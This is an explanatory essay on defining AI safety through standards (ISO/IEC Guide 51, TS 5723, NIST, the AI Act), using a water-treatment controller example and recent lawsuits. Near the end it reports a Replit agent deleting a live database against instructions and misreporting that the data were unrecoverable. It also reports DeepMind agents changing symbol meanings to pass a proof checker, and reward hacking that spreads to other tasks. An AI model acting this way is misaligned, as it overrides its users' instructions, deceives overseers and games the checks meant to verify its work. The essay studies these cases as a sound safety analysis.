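# AI safety as the prevention of unintended harm to life, health, property and the environment

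## What it means for an AI system to be safe

Standards bodies and many regulators use "AI safety" to mean keeping AI systems from causing unintended harm to people, property or the environment. The idea is older than AI. Engineers who build lifts, aircraft and medical devices have long had to show that their products will not injure people in ordinary use, and AI policy now uses the vocabulary they developed for doing so. Some researchers use "AI safety" mainly for the worry that very capable systems might escape human control. The engineering sense can include that worry, but it starts from more ordinary cases.

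In January 2023 the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, a research centre at Northwestern University, brought together safety engineers, AI researchers and lawyers to ask why the field could not define a safe AI system. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond wrote up the discussion in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that an aircraft is safe if it arrives, its passengers are unhurt and it does no damage to the environment. An AI system might count as safe because it harms nobody, because it does more good than harm, because it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or because it might one day do less harm than whatever it replaces. These tests can disagree about the same system. A program that misses fewer tumours than the doctors it replaces passes the third test, but fails the first if patients are harmed by the tumours it still misses.

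### Two definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly run the main system of international technical standards, published the information technology vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723) in 2022. It defines safety as a property of a system. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not bring about a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. *Trustworthiness* adapted this wording from a 2017 standard that treated safety as an "expectation" about a system. It changed "expectation" to "property", and this small change matters because people can expect a system to be safe when it is not.

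The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition in January 2023 in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with others such as security, transparency and fairness. To make systems safer, NIST recommends responsible design by developers, clear information for the organisations that deploy the systems, sensible decisions by those organisations and their users, and records of risk based on real incidents. The technical methods it mentions include simulation, testing in the field of use, live monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended or expected behaviour. NIST gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

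The phrase "under defined conditions" limits a claim of safety to a stated range of circumstances, so a sceptic can ask what the range is and whether the system is currently inside it. Without the phrase, almost nothing would meet the definition, because almost any object could endanger someone in some circumstances. However, a supplier could define the conditions so narrowly that hardly any real use falls within them, and then call the system safe.

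An older document, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, closes most of that loophole. The guide is for people who write standards for products of every kind. It requires them to consider both the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Designers therefore have to allow for people who skip manuals and ignore warnings.

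Guide 51 also defines safety, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC (1990) had earlier defined it as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but the change of adjective makes no difference, because the 2014 edition treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Both words refer to the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Guide 51 says that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and calls this a misunderstanding. It advises standard-writers to avoid the word where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", in case a buyer reads "safety" as a promise that no risk is left.

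In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Ibrahim Habli (2024), a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the older wording to AI, defining AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli reads "caused" broadly. A driverless car's software causes harm directly when it steers the car into someone, and a diagnostic tool can cause harm indirectly, through a doctor who makes the final decision. Habli also offers a second definition that replaces "freedom" with "protection", because freedom from risk is a result that people have to keep working to produce.

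The TS 5723 definition lists what must be protected but doesn't mention risk, whereas Guide 51 and Habli define safety in terms of risk and accept that some risk remains. Suppose a system has a one in a billion chance each year of killing someone. If any chance of harm counts as endangering human life, no system is safe and the TS 5723 definition is useless. If tiny chances don't count, the definition depends on an unstated threshold. Guide 51 makes the threshold explicit, but safety then depends partly on what a society will accept, which is hard to settle and can change. ISO/IEC advise reviewing the tolerable level of risk whenever new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so a machine can stop being safe even if it hasn't changed.

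Guide 51's definition of safety also depends on a list of harms, because a risk is always a risk of something. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This is close to the list in TS 5723, but people disagree about whether AI calls for a longer one that includes discrimination or loss of privacy.

### From hazard to harm

Guide 51 breaks the path to harm into steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. For example, acid in a locked cupboard is a hazard. If a child opens the cupboard, that creates a hazardous situation. If the acid then spills and burns the child, the spill is the hazardous event and the burn is the harm.

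Applying these terms to AI takes a little more care, so here is an invented example. A town takes its drinking water from a slightly acidic river. The treatment plant adds caustic soda, a strong alkali, and the dose is set by an AI controller that its supplier trained on several years of the plant's records. Every minute, the controller reads the flow and acidity of the incoming water and sends a number to the dosing pump. The treated water then stands in a tank, where a separate alarm checks its acidity, and an operator on shift can close the outlet valve and flush the tank into the river. Too much caustic soda can burn the mouths and throats of people who drink the water, and too little leaves the water acidic enough to corrode the pipes.

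One night a sensor at the inlet drifts and reports water far more acidic than it is. The controller orders several times the right dose of caustic soda, and the pump delivers it. The hazard is the caustic soda, which was in the plant all along, and the controller's error lets it into the water at a harmful strength. The wrong reading is a link in the chain of causes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises makers of medical devices, makes the same point about its own field: "no one can be directly harmed by incorrect information". The hazardous situation begins when the water enters the mains. The hazardous event is someone drinking it, and the harm is the burn. Under the TS 5723 definition, the plant has already failed when the water reaches the mains, even if nobody drinks it, because endangering people is enough to count as a failure.

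If the alarm sounds and the operator flushes the tank, this protects the townspeople but harms the fish downstream. ISO/IEC Guide 51 addresses this kind of trade-off by telling standard-writers to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

Risk, in Guide 51, is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The probability depends in turn on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show how these fit together. Say the controller orders a dangerous overdose once in five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. The alarm and the operator between them miss one overdose in fifty. Half of the missed overdoses reach the taps while people are drinking. Then the expected number of harmful episodes is

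0.2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.002 a year,

or one in five hundred years. This is the residual risk, the part that remains with the protective measures in place. If each episode burned fifty people, the average would be 0.1 injuries a year.

This estimate is only as reliable as its middle term, the 0.02 probability that the alarm misses an overdose. Suppose that sensor drift causes all the overdoses and that the alarm relies on the same sensor. The alarm would then miss every overdose, raising that probability to 1. The town could expect a harmful episode every ten years, a fiftyfold increase in risk, even though the controller had not changed.

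Definitions of risk differ in how they combine likelihood and severity. Habli multiplies them, ISO/IEC leave the form of the combination open, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses the term "composite measure". A known drawback of multiplication is that it can give very different harms the same score. If a leaking joint at the plant splashes one maintenance worker every ten years, that also averages 0.1 injuries a year, yet few people would consider it equal to fifty poisoned households once in five centuries. Habli also cautions that risk is not an objective quantity that can simply be calculated, since some of the inputs are hard to measure. The one-in-fifty figure depends on how alert an operator is at three in the morning. The once-in-five-years figure comes from past records, and a drought could create river conditions outside the range of those records.

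### Why safety belongs to a system in its setting

Suppose the supplier sells the same controller to a second town, where the plant has no storage tank, the river floods every spring, and one operator looks after three sites. The second town is in more danger than the first, even though the software is identical. Conversely, a worse controller might be safe at a plant whose pump is too small to deliver a harmful dose.

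This is why Habli calls safety a property of the whole system and includes "the use of AI" in the definition. The setting includes other software, the hardware, the physical surroundings, the people involved, and social conditions such as a hospital's reliance on technology to make up for missing staff. It also includes biases that a model has learned from its training data. NIST adds that the organisation that develops a system often does not know how others will use it, and the organisation that deploys it may not notice that its use carries risks the developer never considered. Laboratory measurements may also differ from what happens in operation.

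A model's supplier still bears some responsibility for safety, because nobody can judge the whole system without knowing how often the model errs, on which inputs and how badly. NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility for a system that is fit for its purpose. But the question "Is this model safe?" is incomplete unless it specifies where the model will be used, for what, and with which safeguards. This is hardest to specify for general-purpose models, which people can put to almost any task. Habli observes that their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a context, and without one there are no defined conditions to test against.

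### Safety and reliability

A system can be reliable without being safe, though people often treat the two as the same. ISO/IEC TS 5723 describes a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety depends on whether the system endangers anyone or anything, and a system that performs as required can still do so if the requirement is wrong.

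Suppose the engineers at the water plant chose a target acidity that suits copper pipes, but the old quarter of the town still has lead pipes, and water at that acidity dissolves a little lead. A controller that hits the target every minute for ten years is very reliable, but it slowly poisons the residents of the old quarter. A different controller stops whenever its sensors disagree and hands the dosing over to the operator. It is unreliable because it stops several times a week, but it endangers no one as long as the operator doses correctly by hand.

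The second case holds only if stopping is harmless. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and a hospital ventilator that switches itself off endangers the patient, so in those settings reliability is a large part of safety. Even at the plant, an operator who has to step in several times a week may tire of it and begin to ignore the alarm. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. This is compatible with the lead pipes example, because a system can have either reliability or safety without the other, but needs both to be trustworthy.

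A related term is robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. NIST adds that a robust system should behave in ways that minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. At the plant, this would include a drought that the defined conditions did not cover.

### The same idea in policy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, includes safety in its AI Principles. Under the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, or in other adverse conditions. "Unreasonable" has the same role here as "unacceptable" in the engineering definition, but the OECD lists the circumstances it covers, while TS 5723 leaves the conditions for others to define. To explain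 what counts as unreasonable, the OECD refers to existing law in areas such as consumer protection, and it leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI.

The American version may soon change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as under revision, and by early December 2026 NIST had not published a successor. According to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these appears in the passage on safety, so the definition could well stay the same. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a companion document on AI in critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes water supply. Newer federal documents may use "super intelligence" in place of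 "AI", a change required of agencies by a September 2026 executive order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). TS 5723 is also under review at ISO/IEC. Guide 51 is less likely to change soon, since ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 text in July 2025.

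## Which harms count as safety harms

Guide 51's list of harms covers only health, property and the environment. A mouth burn caused by caustic soda from the water plant is plainly on the list. It is less clear whether the list includes a chatbot convincing someone that the neighbours are spying on them, or a coding program erasing a company's records. This matters because a supplier checks for the harms on its list before releasing a product and may never check for others.

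### Life

Everyone counts death as a safety harm, so disputes about it tend to concern its cause. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The complaints allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide and violence, assisted with them, or failed to discourage them, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). No court has tried these claims yet. At trial, OpenAI could argue that a person who died by suicide made the final decision and may have been ill long before using ChatGPT.

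The definitions are broad enough to include such a suicide. Guide 51's definition of harm does not mention causes. Habli's definition of AI safety does mention them, but it covers harm that reaches a patient through a doctor's decision, and a suicide also involves a person's decision. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also covers deaths that a system leads to "directly or indirectly".

"Failing to discourage" is the hardest of the allegations to judge, because a chatbot that only answers a question about medicines may seem to have added nothing to the danger. But a missing safeguard can count as a safety defect in a chatbot, just as builders treat a missing railing as a safety defect in a balcony. Builders know that people lean over balconies, and a chatbot company with very many users knows that some of them are suicidal.

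### Psychological injury

The complaints also accuse ChatGPT of encouraging paranoia and delusions, which can ruin a life without injuring the body. Before 2014, the health part of Guide 51's definition of harm read "physical injury or damage to the health of people". Mental illness could already count as damage to health, but "physical" left some doubt, and the 2014 edition dropped the word. Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that safety engineers have long included severe psychological injury, such as trauma, in practice. They place milder effects on mood and emotional wellbeing below the traditional threshold.

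A private lawsuit tests the point more directly than the states' suits do. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a complaint filed in San Francisco in March 2026 for a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who alleges that long conversations with ChatGPT caused severe psychiatric problems and delusions. If a court accepts her account, her health was damaged whether or not she hurt herself. The states rely less on this kind of injury, and Bernard and Hendrix note that most of the states' examples are physical harms or things that can lead to physical harm.

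The states mainly allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by making unfounded claims that its product was safe. A state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without any ruling on whether a delusion is a safety harm. A judge may still have to decide what a parent would take "safe" to mean, and confusion over that meaning led ISO/IEC to discourage the word. Texas filed a similar suit later in October, alleging harmful advice and a product that is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Florida's suit, filed in June, also alleges negligence and breaches of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), so it may produce a clearer ruling on what counts as injury.

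OpenAI's reply to the eight states mostly concerns how much risk remains. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a company statement that "while no system can be perfect," OpenAI has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding to them. These include parental controls and reminders to take a break. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that the version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and eating disorders. OpenAI thus appears to agree with the states that these are safety matters but to disagree about whether it has done enough. The company also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures describe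 typical use, so they are of little use for judging the risk to the rare user who talks to ChatGPT all night.

The remaining difficulty is deciding how severe psychological harm must be to count. Fearnley and Habli cite the view that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it hard to regulate. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, comes close to a definition. It counts damage to psychological health as personal injury if it is "medically recognised". Under its preamble, the damage must affect the victim's general state of health and be of a kind that could require treatment. A psychotic episode would meet that test, but feeling upset for a week after arguing with a chatbot would not. Dependence on a chatbot would have to be assessed case by case.

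### Property and lost data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. A coding agent is an AI program that writes and runs software by itself, over many steps. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the application's live database on the ninth day, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it by returning the database to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

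The deletion injured nobody and broke no machine, so it was a safety failure under Guide 51 only if data are property, which is unclear from the guide's definition of harm. Losing records can harm a company more than losing the computer that held them, which is a good reason to include data. But legal systems differ on whether anyone can own information, and a good copy can undo the loss completely, as it did for Lemkin.

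The Product Liability Directive lists "destruction or corruption of data" separately from injury and property damage, which avoids the argument over whether data count as property. People can claim compensation for all three, and the directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention data.

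The new entry's limits would exclude Lemkin's case, even for a new product sold in Europe. Only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use professionally. Under the preamble, destroyed data do not automatically count as a material loss if the victim can retrieve them at no cost, for instance from a backup. Someone whose agent wiped the only copy of their family photographs would have a better claim, at least for the cost of recovering them. Whether sentimental value counts depends on national law.

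Erasing a business database can still be harmful despite these limits. The directive protects individuals, and a company can usually buy insurance or negotiate a contract with its supplier. It is more useful for a safety engineer to ask what the data were for. If an agent deletes a hospital's record of its patients' drug allergies, someone may die, and the loss is a safety matter whether or not data count as property. That classification matters only when the damage is limited to the data.

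### Pollution and electricity

If fish died when the operator at the water plant flushed the overdosed tank into the river, a wrong output led to environmental damage. Chemical plants had this kind of accident long before AI, and Guide 51 clearly covers it.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues (2023) that includes the large amount of energy used to train and run generative models among the harms of AI. Read literally, Guide 51 could include it too, because "damage to the environment" doesn't require that something has gone wrong. A system can be unsafe even when it works as planned, as the controller that dissolved lead from old pipes was.

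There are good reasons to treat the environmental damage from a system's ordinary power use separately from safety harms. A safety analysis estimates how likely a hazardous event is, whereas the supplier can measure how much power a working system uses. The damage also depends mainly on how the electricity is generated, and nobody can trace one model's share of it to a particular river or forest. ISO has a separate guide, Guide 64, for environmental issues in product standards, so engineers already divide the work in roughly this way. This division is a convention that the definition of harm does not require. A supplier who relies on it should not suggest that a "safe" system is also good for the climate.

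Some cases are borderline. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps a thousand servers busy all weekend, the wasted electricity results from a wrong output, as the spill did. In principle it belongs in the same category as the spill, although the environmental damage would be tiny and the owner would mostly be concerned about the electricity bill.

### How the documents disagree

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a standard to help providers comply with the AI Act. Their May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), starts from Guide 51's definition of harm but removes damage to property and the environment and adds "interference with fundamental rights". Under a note in the draft, damage to property or the environment and disruption of critical infrastructure count only when they can result in injury, damage to health or interference with rights. The introduction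 gives data as an example of property, so a deleted database counts only if its loss can affect people in one of these ways.

The new entry for rights has no such condition. The draft defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, and notes that it need not cause any loss. For example, opening another person's private files without consent interferes with their right to privacy, even if they never find out. The draft therefore counts this as harm, but it counts the death of fish in a river only if people are affected.

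The AI Act treats property differently when it defines a "serious incident", the kind of event that can trigger a duty to notify the authorities. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
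- "serious harm to property or the environment"

This definition counts harm to property and the environment even when it endangers no one. The draft of *AI Risk Management* reproduces the definition with small changes, but the word "harm" in the last item is cross-referenced to the draft's own definition, which covers only health and rights. "Harm to property" makes little sense under that definition, so the committee will probably have to fix the wording. It has time, since the draft is out for comment and its listed publication date is March 2027.

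The table applies the four definitions to five cases.

| Case | Guide 51 | *AI Risk Management* | AI Act, serious incident | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot brings on a psychotic episode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if serious | Yes, if medically recognised |
| An agent erases the only copy of family photographs | Only if data are property | Only through an effect on health or rights | Only if data are property and the harm is serious | Yes |
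| An agent erases a company's database | Only if data are property | Only through an effect on health or rights | Only if data are property and the harm is serious | No |
| A spill kills wild fish and affects no person | Yes | No | Yes, if serious | No |
| A stranger reads private files and does nothing with them | No | Yes | Yes, if it breaches a law protecting fundamental rights | No |

The documents disagree partly because they have different purposes. The directive determines who pays for damage, while the serious-incident definition identifies events that the authorities should know about. The draft standard supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". That phrase doesn't mention property or the environment, and CEN and CENELEC have interpreted "safety" there as protection for people.

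### What a provider must look for before release

These differences determine what a provider has to examine before putting a system on the market. Suppose the draft becomes final unchanged and applies to the water plant's controller. Under both Guide 51 and the draft, the supplier must consider burns from an overdose. Guide 51 also covers corroded pipes as property damage, whereas the draft covers them only because they can release metal into drinking water or cut off the supply.

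The two lists differ in what they require the supplier to do about the fish. Guide 51 requires the supplier to weigh the damage that flushing the tank does to the river. The draft could let the supplier record flushing as a good protective measure and leave the river out of the analysis, as long as nobody drinks from it, fishes in it or otherwise depends on it. If a flush later kills every fish for ten kilometres, it may well be a serious incident under the AI Act, and one that the supplier left out of its analysis while following the standard. Environmental law would probably have made somebody think about the river anyway, but that might have been the plant's owner, who knows far less than the supplier about how the controller fails.

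The draft also adds work that Guide 51 does not require. For example, the controller might record how quickly each operator answers an alarm, and the town might use the records to decide whom to dismiss. This would not burn anyone or kill any fish, but the draft would still require the supplier to consider the operators' privacy and whether using the records is unfair to older staff.

Damage to property may still be covered through the list of rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, to which the draft refers, protects the right to property, so a system that destroys someone's house may interfere with a right. It is uncertain how far this protection extends, because some fundamental rights bind only governments, as *AI Risk Management* notes. Harm to wild fish is not covered in the same way, since the Charter's article on the environment sets a goal for EU policy and does not give individuals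 a right to a clean river.

Adding rights creates a further problem for a method built on acceptable risk. The draft defines an "absolute right" as one that nobody may limit or infringe under any circumstances. An engineer can say that a one in a million chance of a burn is acceptable, but it is odd to call any chance of violating such a right acceptable. One answer is that engineers have to estimate how often customers will be burned by accident, even though nobody may burn them deliberately. That works for accidental violations, but not for a system whose normal operation violates the right, because the probability is then one and the provider has to change the design or give it up.

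### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli see such additions as part of a longer trend. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 to describe how words about harm gradually broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread to milder acts, such as a single unintended slight, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and to new kinds of act, such as shunning a colleague at work, which he calls horizontal creep.

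Fearnley and Habli's argument about AI has two premises. The first is that safety engineering provides the right starting point, because its definition of safety is clear, industrial standards already use that definition, and much AI safety work borrows the field's methods. The second is that people who write about AI now use "safety" for much more than that definition covers. Horizontally, the word has spread to systemic injustices, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, and to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed manipulation, influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among its safety concerns. Vertically, the word has spread to anxiety, low mood and unhealthy dependence on chatbots. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change largely to the technology, since a program that converses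 with millions of people can affect them in ways that a lift cannot.

They decline to call the change good or bad overall, but they describe effects of both kinds. A longer list encourages developers to examine how different risks combine. It also makes them specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The main drawback is that a field with too many responsibilities may do none of them well. After the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the result to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and lay-offs as well. The comparison is a good one, but a narrow definition depends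 on other bodies handling the harms it leaves out. The workplace safety agency can leave discrimination alone because American workers can take it to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A harm from AI that no other body handles may go unexamined.

This history is weakest at its starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people have used "AI safety" to cover catastrophic risks for as long as the phrase has existed. If so, it is more accurate to say that two traditions came to share a name than that concern with extinction entered AI safety from outside. Extinction also involves everyone dying, and death is hardly a new kind of harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli anticipate this objection and argue that existential risk includes the loss of human control and of the capacity to create value, which no list of injuries captures. That is true of some scenarios, but not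 of those in which everyone dies.

Their case for vertical creep is sounder, although two pieces of evidence need correcting. They cite *EmoAgent* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which found that mental state worsened in over 34% of "participants" who talked regularly with character-based chatbots. The participants were users simulated by language models, so the figure does not show how often real people are harmed. They also quote the AI Act as banning manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm". Those words come from the 2021 proposal. The adopted Act refers to "significant harm", which its preamble explains as including important effects on psychological health and on financial interests. The final text therefore covers more kinds of harm than the proposal but sets a higher threshold.

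### Should every harm count?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the widest list of harms. Their "Safety Conception" counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, loss of privacy and economic harm therefore belongs to the field as much as work on engineered pandemics. They compare this definition with two narrower ones, which treat AI safety as the study of catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering.

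They assume that a good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that it should help to reduce harm. They argue that the narrower definitions divide work that is continuous. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. The engineering definition would also exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. As for reducing harm, they argue that a community that chooses projects purely by how much harm they prevent will prevent more than one that first rules out whole categories.

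They respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority by saying that such work would lose only its automatic priority. If preventing catastrophes is the best way to reduce harm, a community that judges projects on merit will still choose it. They also deny that their definition includes everything. Questions about who may legitimately hold power, or about justice for people whom a system has already harmed, are important but not mainly about preventing harm, so they fall outside it. They therefore propose that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on bias should appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophes.

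The argument about reducing harm, however, assumes an ideal community that can rank all projects by the harm they prevent. That community naturally does better than the two it is compared with, which work under restrictions. Real funders would have to compare a wrongful arrest with a poisoned river, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini provide no common scale for doing so. They do not define harm either, so the dispute over which harms to list becomes a dispute over what counts as harm. People in a narrow field at least know which experts to hire and can notice when they have failed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about continuity is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any ranking. A diagnostic program that misses more tumours in dark-skinned patients is biased and also injures people, and the same study of its training data could address both problems.

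Even if their conclusion is right, it is about a research field, whereas Guide 51 defines harm for people who write product standards. A university department can study both hiring bias and chemical burns, but an engineer who approves a dosing controller needs a finite list of harms, a way to assess each one, and a level at which each becomes unacceptable. Discrimination can meet those requirements where the law defines it. Damage to users' critical thinking, which the state attorneys general also allege against ChatGPT, does not meet them yet, because there is no agreement on how to measure it or what level is unacceptable.

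## What makes behaviour unintended, and why that is not the same as unsafe

Many descriptions of AI safety present it as an effort to reduce *unintended behaviour* that causes harm. Behaviour is unintended when it departs from what a specified party, such as the designer, operator or user, meant the system to do. When the controller at the water plant set too high a dose of caustic soda, its behaviour was unintended. When it held the water at the target acidity, it did what its designers intended, but the water dissolved lead from the old pipes and endangered the town. A safety team that looks only for unintended behaviour would find the overdose but could easily miss the lead.

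### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase comes largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda. The paper defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. At the time, public discussion of AI accidents centred on superintelligent machines, which Amodei and colleagues thought made it needlessly speculative. They wanted to treat accidents as practical problems with machine learning. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness but left those subjects to others.

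"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, because each check takes too much time or money. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns the wrong behaviour from too little or badly chosen data.

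Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, later described AI safety as research that "aims to identify causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and develops tools to make them work safely and reliably. CSET's description of the behaviour drops the word "harmful". CSET divided the field into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (making systems easy for people to analyse and understand) and specification (matching behaviour to the designer's intentions). It treated other problems, such as how to train a system's operators, as important but outside its subject.

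Both definitions made sense as descriptions of a research programme for model builders. They are less useful for judging a finished product, because a lot can go wrong after the design work is done. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real cases to find what the 2016 scheme had failed to address. A scheme organised by the steps of technical design does not obviously cover a tired operator's mistakes or a customer's use of the product for something new.

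### Whose intention counts

CSET's definition of specification refers to the designer's intentions, but other people have intentions too. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice software to imitate celebrities saying hateful and violent things, which the users intended but the developer did not.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts more than 200 incidents from a public database, partly by who meant to cause harm. When a company builds a harmful product, the developer and the user usually both intend the harm. In malicious misuse, only the user does. Hoffmann separates the two because they call for different remedies. A government can ban a product built to do harm, but a ban makes less sense for a useful product that a few people abuse.

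Intention is also a matter of degree. Hoffmann places negligence, where developers fail to think about the consequences, and recklessness, where they ignore obvious ones, between deliberate harm and harm that nobody could have foreseen. Outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions, so Hoffmann counts cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable rule for sorting incidents, but it means that "unintended" can include a good deal of carelessness.

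To call behaviour unintended, we have to say whose intentions we mean and give evidence of what that party wanted. The best evidence is usually something written down before the accident, such as a list of requirements or the score used in training, though this may differ from what the party wanted.

### Three gaps between purpose and use

A designer starts with a purpose and turns it into a specification: the instructions, scores and tests that define success for the system. Training then produces behaviour, and people use the system. Behaviour can depart from someone's intentions at each of these steps.

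A system's behaviour can be unintended because its specification doesn't fully capture its designers' purpose. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot could earn the full reward by switching off its cameras. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not want. The specification can also leave something out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list every object in the building.

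*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the problem in terms of policies, a policy being a rule that sets what the system does in each situation. Let Π be the set of all policies open to the system, and Π_H the smaller set that people would accept. If R(π) is the score that policy π earns, an ideal learner finds the policy

π* = the π in Π with the highest R(π).

The specification fails if π* lies outside Π_H. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest cleaning scores 99 because the robot always misses something, while working with the cameras off scores 100. The best-scoring policy is then unacceptable, and better training does not help, because a better learner is more likely to find that policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a higher score does not have to serve every human value. The behaviour the system settles on only has to meet the requirements for its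 use.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem with AI agents that were trying to prove mathematical theorems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an automatic checker accepted or rejected each proof and blocked a few commands that agents might abuse. One agent found an unblocked command that let it change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, so that an unproved claim became trivially true. The text of the theorem stayed the same, and the checker accepted the proof. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. DeepMind wanted proofs of the original theorems, but its checker didn't test whether the symbols still had their original meanings.

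Even a system with the right objective can behave in unintended ways, because it learns from a limited number of examples. A robot that has learned to clean offices may do something dangerous on a factory floor because its training didn't cover the difference. Machine learning researchers use the term *distributional shift* when a system meets inputs unlike those it trained on. Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent errors, where the system gives no sign that it can't handle the situation. Scarce feedback has a similar effect. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object, so it has to guess from the few answers it gets.

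Training can also teach habits that spread beyond the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

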